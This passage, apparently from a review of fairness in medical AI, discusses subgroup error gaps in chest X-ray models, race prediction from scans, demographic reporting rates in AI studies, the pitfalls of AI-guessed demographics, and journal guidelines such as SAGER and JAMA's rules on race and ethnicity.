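Some gaps between groups come from the threshold rather than from how well a model tells sick patients from healthy ones. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker and colleagues found almost equal AUCs for "no finding" in a set of Stanford X-rays (0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian and Black patients), but the error rates at a shared threshold still differed. In *meval*, a paper on software for subgroup analysis, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found the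 same contrast in one model on MIMIC's X-rays.

Most of Lotfinia and colleagues' 117 chest radiograph models showed the same contrast on MIMIC. At Stanford, their second hospital, again no model had a significant AUC gap, but 54 had a false positive gap, with a median of 6 extra false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding.

A low false positive rate sounds like good news for a group, but it often came with more missed findings. The median results for MIMIC patients under 40 illustrate this:

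| Patients under 40 | False alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding | Missed per 100 radiographs with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| White | 28 | 30 |
| Hispanic | 13 | 50 |

The models tended to give Hispanic patients lower scores, so fewer of them crossed the threshold, whether or not they had the finding. In Movva and colleagues' emergency data, too, false positive rates varied between detailed groups more consistently than AUC did.

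Lotfinia and colleagues trained some image encoders, the parts of models that turn pictures into numbers, on equal numbers of X-rays from each race group. The gap in false positive rates within hospitals remained significant in 75 of the 78 resulting models. It also appeared in all 13 models built on an untrained encoder with random settings. This suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the images or the patients rather than from what an encoder learns.

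When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the test patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and about three quarters of the Asian ones from Stanford, so comparing Asian and Hispanic patients largely meant comparing the two hospitals.

Lotfinia and colleagues advise developers to examine the threshold before they retrain a model, which is sensible because changing a threshold takes little work. But they didn't test any new thresholds, and setting a separate one for each race group would bring back the problem of broad categories. Lowering the threshold for all Asian patients would catch more disease in a detailed group with low scores, but would cause more false alarms in one whose scores were already high. Separate thresholds would also require the hospital to know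 each patient's race, and to choose a threshold for patients with several races or none on record.

An alternative is to set thresholds by something other than race. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter that reduced a race gap in underdiagnosis by using a separate threshold for each X-ray view (whether the beam enters the chest from the front or the back). Adjusting for view can't fully solve the problem, because 88 of the 117 models still had a significant race gap in false positive rates when hospital, view and age band were held constant.

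### Models that detect race in scans

Models can also predict a patient's recorded race from the scan itself. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. The models performed well, including on data from other hospitals. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist quoted by MIT, says radiologists can't identify race from these scans.

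Someone who believes that races are biological kinds might see this as proof. Gichoya and colleagues don't. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, and their models learned to predict what patients had said about themselves. They also tested several bodily explanations, without much success:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
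| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| The mammogram itself | 0.81 |

Models also predicted race much less accurately from recorded diagnoses than from chest X-rays. The experiment shows that scans contain information correlated with recorded race in the US, so leaving the race column out of a model's inputs doesn't guarantee that its predictions are independent of race. It doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses this information, or that the information is biological. Models can also recognise which hospital took an X-ray from the markers that staff place on the image, and the hospital isn't a trait of the patient.

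Later studies have looked for the cues. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), an expert panel reviewed the image features that changed as a model became more confident that a patient was Black. The bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the top of the lungs, and the upper lungs looked smaller. The panel noted that average bone density varies between racial and ethnic groups and with age. It knew of no racial difference in lung volume and suggested behaviour and environment as explanations instead. Some of the cues may therefore reflect physical differences, but a difference in group averages does not sort individuals into separate races.

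*RadDiff* (2026) puts more weight on how the images were made. It compares chest X-rays of White and Asian patients and concludes that models can tell the two groups apart largely because of non-biological factors. The comparison used only X-rays for which the model predicted the patient's race with more than 95% confidence. These images may have the strongest technical cues, so the conclusion might not hold for other X-rays.

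A test outside the US gives the best evidence that the models learn something local. *Lost in Translation* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on three US collections and applied them to seven from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam. The sex models had AUCs above 0.98 in the US and above 0.90 in most of the other collections. The race models had AUCs above 0.82 in the US, but their predictions abroad were far from what each country's census would suggest. In the four Asian countries, more than 99% of people would count as Asian under the US definition, so a working model should have labelled nearly every patient Asian.

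The foreign collections had no race labels for individual patients, and a census doesn't reliably show who gets an X-ray in Brazil or Spain. Different equipment could also have caused errors. Sex is probably easier to see in a chest X-ray, so models might still detect it when a change of equipment hides subtler cues. But the same failure would be expected if "Asian" in an American dataset describes a particular mix of Asian Americans X-rayed at particular hospitals.

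The result also affects a proposed remedy for missing data. The review by Yi and colleagues describes using models to guess patients' demographics in collections that don't record them, so that researchers can estimate how unfair a diagnostic model might be. The guesses about race could be badly wrong outside the US. Even within the US, a model trained on broad labels can only return broad labels, so researchers couldn't use its guesses to find a gap between Korean and Indian patients.

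## Reviews of published medical AI studies and what they report about patients

Researchers who have patients' records can split "Asian" into Korean and Indian and retest a model. A hospital considering a product usually can't, so it depends on what published studies report. Walston and colleagues reviewed such studies in radiology. In November 2024 they searched PubMed and a register of products approved for sale in Europe, and found 545 studies that tested a commercial product on outside patients. The studies cover 252 products from 142 manufacturers. One author did the search and recorded the data alone, which leaves more room for mistakes than the usual check by two people.

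| Variable | Studies with patient numbers by group | Studies with performance by group | Studies with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three below | 392 | 83 | 77 |
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |

The figure of 392 in the first row makes the field look better than it is, because a study only had to count its men and women to be included. Race or ethnicity numbers appeared in 45 studies, and 12 of those acknowledged that their patients came mainly from one group. The 77 studies with both patient numbers and results for at least one of the three variables cover 52 products. A buyer would find no such study for the other 200 products.

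Years of calls for better reporting have had no clear effect. The odds that a study reported results by group rose by about 4% per publication year, which was not statistically significant. Walston and colleagues conclude that such reporting "has not become more common", but their estimate is too imprecise to confirm this. Over ten years, the confidence interval runs from a one-third fall in the odds to more than a tripling. Reporting of patient numbers by group did become somewhat more common, mostly because more studies broke patients down by age. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference to whether studies reported results by group, though that confidence interval is also wide.

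Walston and colleagues chose sex, age and race because Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, had found them among the most common variables in 63 imaging studies. This choice is practical, but it limits the review to finding gaps in variables that researchers already use, so no study lost marks for leaving out gender identity.

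### How low a group's sensitivity could be

Walston and colleagues' minimum sensitivity of 66% for women, given 84% overall, uses women's share of everyone tested (47%) where it should use their share of patients with the disease. The size of the resulting error depends on how common the disease is in each sex:

| Disease in women compared with men | Women's share of diseased patients | Lowest possible sensitivity for women |
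|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 31% | 48% |
| Equally common | 47% | 66% |
| Twice as common | 64% | 75% |

Authors could remove this uncertainty by also publishing the number of women with the disease. Women's share of everyone tested would be the correct figure for accuracy, because accuracy is calculated from all patients.

The 84% is an average of 64 sensitivity values from 27 studies of the chest X-ray product Lunit Insight CXR, so sensitivity in any one set of patients may differ.

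By the same formula, a product could miss every patient in a group if the group's share of diseased patients is no larger than the overall miss rate. At 84% sensitivity, this could happen to any group that makes up 16% or less of diseased patients. Korean patients make up 0.25% of MIMIC's emergency patients. If they made up the same share of patients with a disease, overall sensitivity would have to exceed 99.75% to guarantee that the product had caught even one of them.

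### How many patients a comparison needs

Walston and colleagues' requirement of 139 tuberculosis cases per sex comes from the Wilson interval, a way of calculating the range of plausible values for a percentage that stays reliable when the percentage is near 0 or 100. Their target was to know a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points. A simpler textbook formula gives almost the same answer:

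*n* ≈ 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

Of 21 datasets from 16 studies of tuberculosis detectors, 14 did not meet this requirement because they had too few men, too few women or both. The total is the same whether one assumes 90% sensitivity or uses the sensitivity each study reported, although the two sets of 14 differ by one dataset.

A large study can fail this test while a smaller one passes. One dataset has 5,887 people, but only 0.3% of them, about 18, had tuberculosis. Another has 929 people and about 480 cases, which is enough at the 90% target. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) also point out in *KAISEN* that how precisely any audit can measure a sensitivity gap depends on the number of diseased patients in the smaller group. They tested their audit on synthetic patients, so their results concern the method and not any real disparity.

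The estimate of 14 is probably too low for comparing the sexes. The published table applies one tuberculosis rate to both sexes, so a dataset could pass even if few of its women had the disease. More importantly, a sample large enough to estimate each sex's sensitivity to within 5 points can be too small to detect a difference between them. Walston and colleagues list 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) among their assumptions, but the figure of 139 seems to come from precision alone. With 139 cases per sex, a study reaches 80% power only if the gap is at least about 12 points, such as 90% against 78%. Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% with the same power would take about 680 cases of each sex.

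Even the lower requirement quickly becomes impractical as categories narrow. The table assumes that one in ten patients in every group has the disease. The shares for the last two groups are invented.

| Group | Share of patients | Total patients needed for 139 cases in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 2,800 |
| A broad group such as Asian | 14% | 9,900 |
| A detailed group | 2% | 70,000 |
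| Transgender patients | 1% | 139,000 |

The largest of the 21 tuberculosis datasets has 23,954 patients. Researchers who use precise categories will therefore often end up with groups too small to analyse, and merging those groups to get adequate numbers will combine people whose results may differ.

Researchers can record and publish narrow categories without drawing conclusions about each one. If a model misses 11 of 25 cases in a detailed group, they can report a miss rate of 44% with a confidence interval from 27% to 63%. Other researchers can later combine those 25 cases with more from the same group, which they can't do if the paper reports only a total for "Asian".

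*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) recommends treating a small group without a significant gap as unresolved rather than fair. Researchers would publish the raw gap, the group's size, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the study could have detected. If they suspect harm in a group too small to test, they can look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how clinics have treated that group.

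*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses statistical methods that other studies could follow. It reports an interval for each group, tests each group directly against all other patients, and uses a stricter significance threshold to account for the many comparisons. This threshold reduces false alarms but also makes a real gap in a small group harder to detect, which is another reason to publish the intervals.

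Walston and colleagues think it impractical to demand more data from patients, who have a right to keep this information private. They suggest that authors with incomplete records also test the product on a public benchmark with better records. This would help with missing data but not necessarily with unclear data, since MIMIC, for example, has an M/F column and a single column that merges race and ethnicity.

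### Reporting rates outside radiology

In *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, Ong, Hicks and colleagues (2026) reviewed 268 studies published in 15 highly cited eye journals between June 2020 and June 2023. Sex was reported in 122 studies and gender in 35. They add these counts to get 58.6% of studies reporting either one, which is correct only if no study reported both. Race, ethnicity or ancestry appeared in 96 studies (35.8%). The yearly share showed no steady trend, at 46%, 24%, 44% and 35%.

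*Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) covered clinical AI in all specialties and found gender data for 69% of models and race data for 15%. Among American studies, the figure for race was 56%. One reason may be that US forms routinely include a question about race, while many other countries' forms don't.

Companies publish even less in the summaries that accompany new devices in the US. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which covers 168 devices from 2024, 43.5% of summaries included patients' sex and 15.5% included their race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 4.5% of summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023 included demographic information. The difference could reflect better reporting in 2024 or different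 criteria.

| Review | Material | Sex or gender reported | Race or ethnicity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | Commercial radiology products | 81%, leaving out single-sex studies | 8% |
| Ong and colleagues | AI in eye care | 58.6% | 35.8%, including ancestry |
| Otokiti and colleagues | Clinical AI in general | 69% | 15% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | Devices authorised in 2024 | 43.5% | 15.5% |

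These percentages describe different kinds of documents, so they don't show that eye researchers are more careful than radiologists. A third of the eye studies had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has policies on collecting and reporting such data.

Researchers don't always use the data they have to assess fairness. Rountree and colleagues examined 45 influential models that predict heart disease or severe COVID-19. Some of the papers compared AUCs between groups, but none used a formal fairness measure such as equalized odds. In 18 of the 24 papers with race or ethnicity data, more than half of the participants came from a single group.

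### Missing data and mislabelled data

Nearly all the figures above measure missing data, such as when a paper doesn't report race, rather than mislabeled data, such as when a paper lists White, Black and Hispanic under "ethnicity". The figures can even hide mislabeling, because a reviewer who only checks whether gender data exist will count "gender: 52% male" as a success.

The best evidence that mislabelling is common comes from *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which covered 467 papers. Of these, 56% examined race or ethnicity and 52% examined sex or gender. The reviewers merged each pair because the papers were often too imprecise to tell the variables apart. Fairness researchers have more reason than most to define their groups, but two thirds of the papers used only public datasets, and MIMIC was among the most popular,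 so many researchers could not have found out what their columns meant. Liu and colleagues don't say how many papers were imprecise, so the size of the problem is unknown.

Reviewers' own wording varies as well:

- Liu and colleagues write "gender/sex" and "ethnicity/race", and explain why.
- Rountree and colleagues write "race or ethnicity" and admit that the practice is imprecise.
- Walston and colleagues write "race/ethnicity" throughout without defining it.
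- Otokiti and colleagues report in their abstract that 84% of models lacked data on *racial* composition, then give the same result under *ethnicity* in their table.

Writing "sex/gender" or "race/ethnicity" is defensible when the original papers don't distinguish the two variables. But a reviewer who records both in one column can't later work out how many authors had confused them.

Ong and colleagues come closer to measuring confusion in the 90 NIH-funded eye studies. They checked whether each study used the NIH's terms for the variable it claimed to report. A study passed if it reported "sex" as male and female, and failed if it reported it as men and women. They also noted whether each study explained how the data were obtained.

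| Variable | Studies that reported it | Used the NIH's terms | Explained how they obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 44 | 29 | 12 |
| Gender | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Race | 41 | 10 | 7 |
| Ethnicity | 31 | 1 | 1 |

This is nearly the same test that Deb and colleagues applied to MDCalc, where 16 of 84 tools failed, and it has the same weakness. Ong and colleagues caution that correct terms don't show what the researchers measured. A study can also fail without conflating the concepts, since it might fail on race merely because it left out a category. The last column is more informative because it shows that none of the 14 studies that reported gender explained where the information came from, so readers can't tell whether any of them measured gender.

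*Sex- and gender-related aspects of patient safety in radiation oncology*, an October 2026 review that isn't about AI, uses a better method. It distinguishes between the term used in each study, the variable measured and the reviewers' own classification. The reviewers classified 20 studies as reporting sex and 17 as unclear. The unclear group included studies that used "gender" for a female/male variable without establishing what it meant. Reviewers of medical AI could do the same, but they would have to read each paper's methods, not just its table of patients.

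Pressure to report more demographic data could make the labels less accurate, because researchers with a single M/F column can satisfy a request for either sex or gender data by changing the heading. The problem may matter most in fields such as psychiatry, where social roles plausibly affect both symptoms and diagnosis. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Adolescents' Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, found that nearly three quarters of studies reported the sex distribution, but it found no reported distinction between sex and gender.

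### Claiming a sex difference without testing for one

Even authors with well-defined groups can make the mistake that Albert and Delano warn about, which is to claim a sex difference because an effect is statistically significant in only one sex. Suppose an AI tool helps radiologists find tumours, and the benefit is exactly the same for both sexes:

| Patients | Cases read without AI | Cases read with AI | Found without AI | Found with AI | *p* value |
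|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 300 | 70% | 80% | Below 0.01 |
| Women | 100 | 100 | 70% | 80% | 0.10 |

By the usual 5% standard, the benefit is significant in men and not in women. An author could publish this as a tool that works only for men, although the only difference in the table is the number of patients. The correct approach is to compare the two improvements directly, which statisticians call testing for an interaction:

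interaction = (80% − 70%) in men − (80% − 70%) in women = 0

The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from about −14 to +14 points, so the study provides no evidence of a sex difference but can't rule out a fairly large one.

*Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the mistake is in a sample of 200 articles from 2019 to 2023 whose titles claimed a sex- or gender-dependent effect. Only 48 (24%) had a valid test that supported the title, while 111 had tested each sex separately. In another 18, the right test gave a non-significant result, which contradicted the title. Articles in prestigious journals were no better. An earlier review, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found the right test in only 29% of the studies that needed one.

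Half of the 200 articles were about people and most of the rest were about rodents. The sample wasn't drawn from medical AI, so the 24% can't be applied to AI studies, although the reasoning can. Olivier and colleagues also merged sex and gender in their own analysis, on the grounds that none of the 200 articles analysed both.

The right test depends on the question. *Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility* distinguishes differences in a trait, which involve two variables, from differences in an effect, which involve three. Whether a model misses more women than men involves two variables, sex and whether the model caught the disease, and can be answered by directly comparing the model's sensitivity in women and in men. Whether the model helps women less than men adds a third variable, the use of the model, and requires the interaction test. Showing that the product met its target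 in one sex and fell short in the other is not enough in either case.

An interaction test also can't show what M and F represent. If the two groups differ significantly, the reason could be anatomy, how doctors treat patients or how the hospital filled in the column.

### Using AI to guess missing demographics

One argument for having a model predict missing sex or race labels is that dropping incomplete records can remove a much larger share of some groups than of others. In the 5.86 million records that Ouyang and colleagues linked to census data, race and ethnicity were missing for 18% of White patients but 35% of Asian patients and 39% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

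Predictions of patients' recorded sex, race and ethnicity can appear accurate. *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes models trained on two American X-ray collections that predicted recorded sex in MIMIC's chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.95 and recorded race with an AUC of 0.89. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* used personal and neighbourhood data on 5,309 children in Atlanta to predict race and ethnicity. With only Black, White and "Other" as options for race, the best methods got race right for 84% of the test children and ethnicity right for 91%. They did worst on the smaller categories, Hispanic and "Other", for which an audit would most need reliable labels.

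Another widespread method estimates race from a person's surname and address. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the surname tables it uses still combine Asian people with Pacific Islanders, so most of these estimates can't separate the two. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets labelled in various ways, some by algorithm, in which more than 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native had a different label.

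Such errors can make an unfair model look fair. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. A diagnostic model misses the disease in 20% of group A and 40% of group B, and a second model correctly predicts group membership for 85% of the patients in each group.

| Guessed group | Actual members | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 765 from A, 15 from B | 153 + 6 = 159 | 20% |
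| B | 135 from A, 85 from B | 27 + 34 = 61 | 28% |

The real gap is 20 points, but the audit finds about 7 because most of the patients it places in group B belong to group A.

Wrong guesses about race can also make an audit report a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose the model misses the disease in 20% of patients in each group, but the 135 patients wrongly guessed as B have blurry X-rays, and the model misses it in 40% of them. The audit would then report false negative rates of 32% for B and 17% for A. This risk seems especially high in imaging, where the guess about race and the diagnosis both come from the same picture.

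*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) likewise concludes that regression-based audits using guessed race can hide real disparities or produce false ones. It recommends using them as a diagnostic aid rather than a definitive measure of discrimination. That seems right for medicine too. A hospital could use guessed labels to decide where to look, then ask a sample of patients directly and publish how often the guesses were wrong in each group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds that readers need to know how much an audit's result varies anyway before they can attribute a change to the missing labels.

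A model that predicts missing demographic labels can at best fill an empty column. It can't correct a badly defined column because it learns to reproduce the labels it was trained on. If it was trained on an M/F field of unknown origin, it will return M or F for a transgender patient, but that label won't reveal the patient's gender identity or which meaning of sex the original hospital used. It will also return a label for patients who declined to give one.

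## SAGER and the JAMA guidance on naming the variables

Authors can tell readers what they know about a data column, even though no model can recover what an "M" or "Hispanic" in an old record meant. Medical journals had rules on this before checklists for AI studies such as TRIPOD+AI covered it. The best known are the SAGER guidelines on sex and gender and the guidance on race and ethnicity in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA).

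### Sex and gender under SAGER

A panel of 13 experts from nine countries wrote the SAGER (Sex and Gender Equity in Research) guidelines for the European Association of Science Editors. In *Sex and Gender Equity in Research*, Heidari, Babor and colleagues (2016) report that few journals had policies on sex or gender at the time. They surveyed four samples, totaling 716 editors, scientists and other people in publishing. On average, only 7% of a sample said their journal had such a policy.

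| Part of the article | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | The participants' sex, if the study included only one |
| Methods | How the design took sex and gender into account, why anyone was left out, and how the authors determined participants' sex |
| Results | Data separated by sex and, where appropriate, gender, whether or not a difference appeared |
| Discussion | What sex and gender imply for the findings, or why the authors did no such analysis |

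The methods rule applies most directly to an unexplained M/F column. Authors should state whether they determined sex from self-report, a physical examination, a genetic test or "other means". Health records, the usual source in medical AI, fall under "other means". An author can therefore comply by naming the health record without telling readers whether the patient, a clerk or a midwife supplied the entry.

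The results rule is useful even when groups are small. Heidari and colleagues advise against adding a gender analysis afterwards if the study can't support one, but they still want authors to publish the raw data by sex and gender so that other researchers can pool them.

SAGER has two weaknesses. Many of its rules apply only "where appropriate", so authors decide when to follow them. As Heidari and colleagues acknowledge, it also has no explicit recommendations on transgender and other gender-diverse people, because most studies are too small to detect differences for them.

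Support for the guidelines has grown since 2016. According to *The importance of integrating gender differences in nursing research*, the World Health Organization has adopted them, and five of seven major Korean nursing journals include them in their instructions to authors. A group of orthopaedic editors endorsed them in *Improving How Orthopaedic Journals Report Research Outcomes Based on Sex and Gender*, but promised only to discuss ways to enforce them, such as adding questions to submission and review forms.

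### Race and ethnicity under the JAMA guidance

Flanagin, Frey and Christiansen (2021), in *Updated Guidance on the Reporting of Race and Ethnicity*, set the rules for JAMA and its sister journals, and added them to the AMA's style manual. Authors should report:

- who identified each participant's race and ethnicity, and from what source, such as self-report, a researcher's observation or a health record
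- which categories they used, including what "other" contains
- why they collected the information, and whether a funder required it

The guidance favours specific categories over broad ones, even when the numbers are small, unless this could identify participants. Authors should also give at least the number of people who reported more than one race.

The JAMA guidance no longer recommends the merged term "race/ethnicity". Flanagin and colleagues prefer "race and ethnicity", because a slash often means "and/or" and can confuse readers. This changes the wording more than the data, since the merged column in Pfohl and colleagues' Stanford study would still combine race and ethnicity without the slash. The requirement to list the categories is more useful, because a reader who sees "Hispanic" listed next to "Black" can at least ask how Black Hispanic patients were classified.

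JAMA's editors later turned to sex and gender. In *Draft Guidance on Reporting Gender, Sex, Gender Identity, Sexual Orientation, and Age*, Flanagin, Frey and colleagues (2024) invited comments on proposed rules for reporting these subjects.

### The two-step question

Journal rules apply once the data exist. The 2022 National Academies panel on sex and gender worked on the earlier stage, the form itself. Its two questions read:

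1. "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?" The options are female and male.
2. "What is your current gender?" The options are female, male, transgender and "I use a different term", with a space to write it in. American Indian and Alaska Native respondents also see "Two-Spirit", an umbrella term for gender identities specific to Indigenous peoples.

People can decline to answer either question. Researchers then combine the answers:

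| Assigned at birth | Current gender | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Female | Female | Cisgender woman |
| Male | Male | Cisgender man |
| Female | Male | Transgender man |
| Male | Female | Transgender woman |
| Either | Transgender | Transgender |
| Either | A different term | As written, for example non-binary |

Adding "transgender" as a third box next to male and female would miss many transgender people, because they would tick one of the other two. The National Academies panel cites a test of the two-step question in which half of the people counted as transgender had given their gender as male or female. In a clinical study, the recorded proportions of transgender men and women nearly doubled when two questions replaced one.

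A yes/no question, "Do you consider yourself transgender?", has a different problem, because even a low rate of mistaken answers can put many cisgender patients in the "transgender" group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are transgender and all of them answer correctly, but 1% of the other 9,900 tick "yes" by mistake. The group then contains 100 transgender patients and 99 cisgender ones. A model's error rate for the group would be close to the average of its error rates for transgender and cisgender patients, which could hide a serious failure on transgender patients.

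Patients seem to mind questions about sexual orientation and gender identity less than staff might fear. In a trial at several Midwestern clinics, 3% of middle-aged and older patients were uncomfortable with them, the same share as for other questions on the form.

The panel acknowledges several weaknesses. A person who is both female and transgender can mark only one box, and there is no box for "non-binary". Some transgender people find the question about sex at birth sensitive. Neither answer records the anatomy or hormone levels that a medical model may need.

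The panel also recommended that the NIH collect gender by default, and sex only where bodily traits are relevant. The Life of Science's *Recording sex and gender data in clinical settings* (2025) describes a field without a consensus on which to prioritize. Some researchers want sex data to come first, others regard biological sex as itself socially constructed, and others want both kinds of data. The disagreement may matter less for medical AI than it seems, because a model that predicts disease nearly always involves the body, and the panel wants gender recorded whenever sex is.

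### The National Academies on race and ethnicity

The 2025 National Academies committee on biomedical research asks for more detail than JAMA does. It says researchers who use race or ethnicity should define both, even if they only reuse someone else's data. They should also state when the data were collected, which version of the federal categories applied, whether anyone combined categories (as in a merged Hispanic group), and whether any values were estimated (as with race labels guessed by a model).

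The committee is also stricter about small groups. It opposes combining categories solely to gain statistical power. It also rejects the label "Other", which JAMA allows if authors define it, and suggests "Remaining participants" instead. Its main alternative to combining categories is to recruit extra people from small groups. This is sound advice for a new study, but a team with a finished database can't follow it. Such a team can still describe every group, including those too small to analyse, as the committee also suggests.

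For AI models and medical devices, the committee wants developers to report performance across a range of racial and ethnic groups.

### One methods paragraph, before and after

Here is an invented paragraph of a common kind:

> We trained the model on 20,000 adults from our hospital's health records. We compared its sensitivity by gender (male, female) and race/ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, other).

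A version that follows the rules could read:

> We trained the model on the records of 20,000 adults whom our hospital admitted between 2015 and 2020. Recorded sex is the M or F in the registration system. Clerks entered it from identity documents or the patient's answer, and the records do not show which. The hospital did not ask about gender identity in those years, so we could not identify transgender patients. Patients answered separate questions on race and ethnicity, with the 1997 federal categories as options. Clerks answered for patients who could not. To match earlier studies, we counted everyone who ticked Hispanic as Hispanic, including 310 patients who also ticked Black. Our groups are Asian, Black, Hispanic, White and remaining patients (130 American Indian or Alaska Native, 60 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, 230 with several races). We used these variables only to compare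 the model's sensitivity between groups.

"Recorded sex" is a cautious label. SAGER reserves "sex" for a biological distinction, as far as authors can confirm it, and these authors can't confirm it. The 310 is probably the most useful number, because readers can see from it that the result for Black patients leaves those people out. SAGER would also require the authors to report the model's sensitivity for each sex in the results, even if they found no gap.

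The new version is several times longer, and writing it requires someone at the hospital who knows how registration worked. If nobody does, the authors should say so instead.

### How far authors comply

*Variations in how medical researchers report patient demographics* (Lynn-Green, Ofoje and colleagues, 2023) provides a baseline from before the JAMA guidance. It covers 594 articles published in 2020 by four journals, including JAMA and *The Lancet*. According to *Optimizing patient-reported sociodemographic measures in health care*, these articles commonly reported age and sex, but reported gender identity, race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status inconsistently.

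*Comparison of Reporting Race and Ethnicity in Medical Journals* (Flanagin, Cintron and colleagues, 2023) then checked whether the guidance had changed reporting in JAMA and two sister journals. *Adherence to Updated Race and Ethnicity Reporting Guidance in Ophthalmology Journals* (Rajeswaren, Croniger and colleagues, 2025) checked 525 articles against the same guidance in three leading eye journals, only one of which belongs to the JAMA group.

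| | JAMA journals, mid-2021 (before) | JAMA journals, early 2022 (after) | Eye journals, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported race or ethnicity | 54.5% | 67.4% | 54.3% |
| Explained how, or by whom, it was determined | 50.0% | 74.1% | 31.9% |
| Defined "other", where used | 70.4% | 84.8% | 28.0% |
| Listed groups alphabetically | 16.7% | 92.6% | 23.2% |

The percentages below the first row cover only articles that reported race or ethnicity. In the JAMA journals, the rises in explanations and in alphabetical order were statistically significant, but the rise in reporting race or ethnicity at all was not. The largest improvement was in alphabetical order, which a copy editor can fix without consulting the authors. Flanagin and colleagues, several of whom helped write the guidance, couldn't tell whether authors or editors had made the changes. They also had no comparison group of other journals,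 and medicine was paying more attention to racism generally at the time.

Results from the eye journals suggest that race and ethnicity are still often confused when journals enforce the guidance less. Of the 285 articles with race or ethnicity data, 37.2% treated the two as a single category and 19.0% labelled one as the other. The mislabelling rate in the same journals was 38% in 2019, so there may have been real progress.

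Rajeswaren and colleagues left out studies that used AI to predict outcomes or learn from data. Most of the AI eye care studies that Ong and colleagues checked didn't explain where their demographic data came from either.

Adopting the rules doesn't guarantee compliance either. *Addressing ethical challenges in the reporting of race and ethnicity population descriptors* examined 61 articles from 2024 in *Biological Psychiatry*, which had adopted the AMA rules. Thirty reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, and only one met every rule, largely because its participants were so alike that many of the rules didn't apply. Wyatt-Nash, Wondwossen and colleagues found in *Opportunity to Integrate the American Medical Association's Inclusive Language Guidance* that many physicians' organisations and their journals lacked guidance on inclusive language.

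### Boilerplate, old data and American categories

Critics can fairly object that the rules produce boilerplate. One of JAMA's model paragraphs gives an NIH mandate as the reason for reporting race and ethnicity, and any NIH-funded team could paste that sentence into its paper. The National Academies committee on biomedical research concedes that some people see the practice as box-checking.

In response, the guidance calls for a scientific reason tied to the research question and details of where the data came from. Those details are harder to copy from another paper, because dates, merged categories and missing options differ between databases. The objection therefore seems stronger against the rule on why researchers collected race than against the rules on who recorded it and in what categories. Even a stock phrase such as "from the health record" shows that the study did not get the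 data by asking its participants.

Another objection is that better wording can't improve old data. Rajeswaren and colleagues accept that authors who reuse a dataset are usually bound by its categories, and ask them to discuss its limits instead. Their own counts suggest that old data explain only part of the problem:

| Source of race or ethnicity data | Articles | Labelled race as ethnicity or the reverse |
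|---|---|---|
| Collected for the study | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Reused from an earlier study | 69 | 13 (19%) |
| Not specified | 190 | 38 (20%) |

Three errors in 27 articles are too few to show that new data are better. Because most articles are in the bottom row, readers usually can't tell whether an old dataset caused the error.

Authors can also make old data worse by cleaning them. *A systematic review of real-world evidence on the clinical relevance* of testing for CYP2D6, a gene that affects how the body processes some drugs, describes a study that discarded samples when a patient's genetic sex and recorded sex did not match. This removes clerical errors, but it probably also removes transgender patients and some people with intersex traits. Reporting the number of mismatches would have been more informative.

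The last objection is that US categories don't work well in other countries. Researchers outside the United States often don't report race. *Racial and Ethnic Representation Reporting in Orthopaedic Research* found that 252 of 899 American studies (28%) reported race, compared with only 22 of about 550 studies from elsewhere (4%).

JAMA's guidance accepts that racial and ethnic categories differ by place, and one of its model paragraphs describes participants from eight African countries. The National Academies committee calls the US federal categories "unique to the United States". The Canadian journal *CMAJ* uses a Canadian institute's definitions of race and ethnicity (Stanbrook and Salami, 2023, *CMAJ's new guidance on the reporting of race and ethnicity*).

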